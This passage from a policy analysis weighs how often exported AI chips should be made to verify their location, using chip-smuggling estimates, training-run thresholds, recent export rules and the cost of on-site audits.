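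IAPS sorts adversaries by how much they have to lose. Some, such as an international company that depends on its good standing with regulators, are very worried about being caught, while others have a moderate or high incentive to cheat despite the risk. A company in the first group would probably comply under almost any interval, because being caught once could destroy its business. IAPS thinks that ping checks combined with a chip registry would make faking locations at scale impractical for most adversaries other than states. The state-backed laboratory is therefore the most likely to defeat the check itself, so the figures below overstate how much any interval would hinder it.

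### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI published the newest cumulative estimate in April 2026. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The median is 466,000 in actual chips.

Epoch AI estimated the number of diverted chips in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this total for false or overstated allegations, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators have found about a quarter of all diversion. This gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of vendors in China by the volume each one sells, which gave a median of 700,000. The two estimates are fairly close, but some orders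 are counted in both, and the assumed detection rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

CNAS's earlier estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024 looks slightly low beside Epoch AI's 169,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000. CNAS put smuggled chips at 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%. Epoch AI now puts them at roughly a third of China's total AI computing.

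Customs records are consistent with this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 90,000 chips at $35,000 each.

Two of the twelve cases that Epoch AI lists account for more than four fifths of the chips. It counts about 80,000 in the Super Micro case and 50,000 for Megaspeed. The Megaspeed number is the gap between the 136,000 GPUs the company reportedly imported and the 86,000 Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown that the missing 50,000 went to China, and Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof of it. The other ten cases range from 6 chips to 10,000.

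A diverted cluster of 10,000 chips is realistic, since three of these cases were at least that large. No case describes 100,000 chips going to a single buyer. 660,000 H100-equivalents could fill six clusters of that size, but the buyers seem to be scattered. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

### Five intervals compared

The next table shows each diverter's gain before its first missed check-in, assuming one shared due date and no grace period. The reseller ships at a steady rate for six months and must get each chip checked in within one interval of export. The laboratories move their chips in 10 days, but a further column uses 23 days for the large run, the fastest move estimated earlier for 100,000 chips. The operator moves its 1,000 chips in 4 days.

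| Interval | Reseller: share of shipments already gone | Small run completed | Large run completed | Large run completed, 23-day move | Operator: days of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| One week | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3 |
| One month | 17% | 61% | 12% | 4% | 26 |
| One quarter | 50% | 100% | 48% | 41% | 86 |
| Half a year | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 176 |

Daily check-ins leave no diverter time for unobserved work, because even the fastest air freight takes about two days. Weekly check-ins work equally well against both laboratories, since neither could move its chips within a week. Only a small, quick diverter, such as the operator with its three days, gains from a weekly interval instead of a daily one. Daily check-ins also raise the alarm up to six days sooner than weekly ones, less any time the system needs to confirm a bad reading.

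With a one-month interval, laboratories begin to gain. They can complete 61% of the small run in 20 days, using about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice what DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took. They can complete only 4% of the large run in seven days, but on 100,000 chips that is about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate for all of GPT-4's training.

A quarterly interval no longer constrains the small run. The laboratory could finish with 47 days to spare, enough time to complete most of another run and a half. The large run would still be less than half done when the check-in came due. A quarterly schedule would therefore significantly constrain only the state-backed laboratory, which is also the best equipped to fake a check-in.

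Half a year is long enough for five small training runs in succession or nearly all of the large one. The Data Center Validated End User programme required half-yearly reports, but BIS removed it in its November rule, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The same rule requires monthly reports on chips sent without a licence to American-owned buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Those reports list quantities and destinations, but nobody has to check that the chips are still there a month later.

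For a reseller, the interval determines how many shipments go out before the first alarm. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* mentions a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. If they shipped steadily, a one-month limit would have raised an alarm after about 1,300 chips, and a half-year limit only after all of them.

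Epoch AI's figure of 280,000 smuggled chips for 2025 comes to about 23,000 a month. If missed check-ins closed every smuggling channel, each month added to the check-in interval would let through about 23,000 more chips. This is an upper limit, because smugglers set up new companies when they lose old ones.

### The thresholds and how they move

A check-in can fall due before a run ends only if the interval is shorter than the move time plus the length of the run. With a 10-day move, the interval must be shorter than 43 days for the small run and 175 days for the large one.

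| Run | Fast move | Typical move | Slow move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 chips | 43 days | 55 days | 92 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips | 188 days | 212 days | 299 days |

These figures use the transit and handling times estimated earlier. A monthly interval is shorter than every threshold in the table. A quarterly interval is too long to constrain the small run unless the move is delayed.

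A 180-day interval is a borderline case for the large run, because the move and the run together would take 175 to 188 days. With a 23-day move, the laboratory would be 8 days short of finishing when the check-in fell due, which an ordinary two-week grace period would cover.

Faster chips lower the thresholds far more than a quick crew can. Epoch AI thinks about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, and by its conversion figures, a B200 equals about two and a half H100s. If training speeds up by the same factor, 10,000 B200s would finish the small run in 13 days, and the threshold would fall from 43 days to 23, making a monthly interval too long. For the large run with a fast move, the threshold would fall from 188 days to 89, so a quarterly interval would be a day too long.

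### Does the interval have to be shorter than the move plus the run?

The thresholds suggest a simple rule, which is to keep the interval below the move time plus the length of the run to be prevented. The argument for it has four premises:

1. The diverter does its harm by finishing a particular training run.
2. That run takes a fixed number of days once the chips are working.
3. The authorities learn of the diversion when the first check-in falls due.
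4. They can then stop the run.

The first premise applies only to the two laboratories, because a reseller has no training run to finish and an operator does harm from its first day. Even for a laboratory it is only partly true, because a run that stops at 61% leaves a saved checkpoint that other chips can continue from.

The diverter can also choose the length of its run, which weakens the second premise. A laboratory that knows it has 20 days will plan a 20-day run and get a somewhat weaker model. To compensate, it can add chips, buy faster ones or wait for better algorithms. A regulator who picks one threshold for the interval is therefore limiting the size of the model that a given cluster can train in secret.

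The third premise can be wrong in either direction. If due dates are staggered, the first chips in a large fleet fall due almost at once, long before day I. If the diverter brings its chips back for each check-in, none ever become overdue. With a 42-day interval, just inside the 43-day threshold, and a 10-day move each way, the chips get 22 days of work in the first cycle and finish the remaining 11 on day 63. Only an interval of 20 days or less would rule this out on timing alone, though moving 10,000 chips back and forth would be very hard.

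The fourth premise is the weakest. Any delay between the due date and an effective response must be subtracted from the threshold. If the authorities could stop the chips within 7 days, the threshold for the small run would be 36 days instead of 43. If they took 60 days, the run would finish first, however short the interval. For the large run, with a 23-day move and a 60-day response, the threshold would be 128 days, so a quarterly interval could still work.

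No such response currently exists for chips in a Chinese data centre. An interval below the rule's threshold is necessary for a timely warning but not sufficient to stop a diverter, because the warning may not lead to any action.

### Objections to frequent check-ins

The best reason to check weekly for a diversion that nobody can reverse is that the warning exposes resellers. Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. But this does little to constrain a laboratory that already has the 10,000 chips it needs.

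The Semiconductor Industry Association's claim that chip tracking is potentially infeasible has become harder to defend. According to Infobae, Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, though they never put this in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it. Nvidia now requires some customers to use its own location tool. If software can verify a chip's location once, it can repeat the check daily with little added difficulty.

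Cost is not a strong objection to short intervals either. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. That total stays roughly the same however often the servers ping.

The burden on honest companies is a better argument. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, warned that lawful firms would spend money on unproven systems and on reporting false positives while sophisticated smugglers carried on. He is right that honest owners' chips would trigger nearly all the alarms, since those owners hold most of the chips. A regulator can reduce the problem by pinging chips often but demanding an explanation only after several days of silence, though waiting loses some of the time that a short interval saves.

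Hoefer also thinks that owners could easily reroute or disable simple pings. Rerouting slows a timed reply, so the chip looks farther away than it is, and disabling the reply causes a missed check-in. The IAPS warning about technically advanced adversaries is more serious, and CSET thinks the method's shortcomings limit its net value. CSET's proposed testing period would at least let BIS learn how many legitimately held chips miss check-ins at each interval before anyone faces a penalty.

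Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by legal import or domestic production. If smugglers added only 290,000, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of the total. These figures don't support Nvidia's claim in October that diversion is trivial compared with the capacity China already has. Nvidia was referring to the diversion that authorities and journalists had found, and courts have confirmed only a small part of that, but even the public allegations come to a quarter of what China acquired by other means.

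### What a laboratory can use instead

No check-in interval affects chips that smugglers have already delivered. A Chinese laboratory that wants 2,000 chips can look for them on the domestic grey market, where chips are long past their last possible check-in. Check-ins could still help to count these chips. CNAS argued that location checks would identify smuggled devices and the exporters that sold them. A single request to every exported chip could narrow the current estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million smuggled chips, although some honest owners would also fail to respond. The smuggled chips also matter less as newer ones come out.

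Renting is a more lasting alternative, because rented chips never move and so pass every check-in. Until November, American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, so Epoch AI leaves rented computing out of its smuggling estimate.

BIS's rule of 16 November 2026 applies its 750-H100 limit to data centres anywhere in the world and counts linked centres as one. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a centre will exceed the limit for companies based in China, Macau or other restricted countries. According to The National Law Review, the rule also applies when a centre starts renting to such customers after delivery. Centres that already do so have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, so their deadline is 17 February 2027.

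Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability and that the rule also covers remote access used to train models for restricted companies. Suppliers have to ask who the data centre's customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

Under the rule, a laboratory could still lawfully rent 750 H100s and do about 2 × 10^24 FLOP of work in a quarter. The rule may also be open to legal challenge. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, and had supported a bill that would let it regulate such services, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

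If the rule holds, renting chips will be harder and diverted chips will be more attractive, so check-ins will be more useful than they were a year ago. If a court strikes the rule down, a laboratory can go back to renting, and a strict check-in interval will mostly hinder those who need the chips in their own building.

Chinese laboratories may also be able to buy some chips lawfully. Since January 2026, BIS has considered licences for sales to China of the H200, a faster relative of the H100, case by case (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). A laboratory that can buy H200s has less reason to smuggle them, so demand for smuggled chips probably shifts towards the newer B200s and B300s. A monthly interval no longer stops the small run on those chips.

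Some critics expect tracking to drive foreign buyers to Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing as Nvidia in 2026, so few buyers could switch soon. No American check-in system would cover Huawei's chips. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

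### Lawful sites that only an inspector can check

Some lawful owners keep their data centres disconnected from the internet for security, so their chips can't answer a ping. The CAIS Action Fund suggests periodic on-site audits for these sites. Shorter intervals would then cost more, because each check requires a visit.

Suppose there are 100 such sites abroad and an inspector tests 29 randomly chosen chips at each visit, enough for a 95% chance of detecting the loss of a tenth of a site's chips. Shavit assumed that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year.

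| Interval | Visits a year | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 36,500 | 1,059 |
| One week | 5,200 | 151 |
| One month | 1,200 | 35 |
| One quarter | 400 | 12 |
| Half a year | 200 | 6 |

Monthly visits to 100 sites would need more people than the 25 enforcement officials BIS has overseas, and would add 1,200 visits a year to the roughly 1,400 end-use checks BIS made worldwide in 2024. Weekly visits are not feasible without a large force of private auditors. Avellar and Grunewald would reserve inspections for high-risk exports rather than make them routine.

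Quarterly visits look affordable, but if the dates are fixed, the owner of 10,000 chips could complete the small run between two visits. The same number of visits would be more effective on random dates with a day's notice. If visits come every 90 days on average, the chance that one falls within the 43 days of the move and the small run is about 38%. For the large run, the window is 188 days and the chance is about 88%. Random visits averaging one a month would raise the chance for the small run to 76%, at three times the cost.
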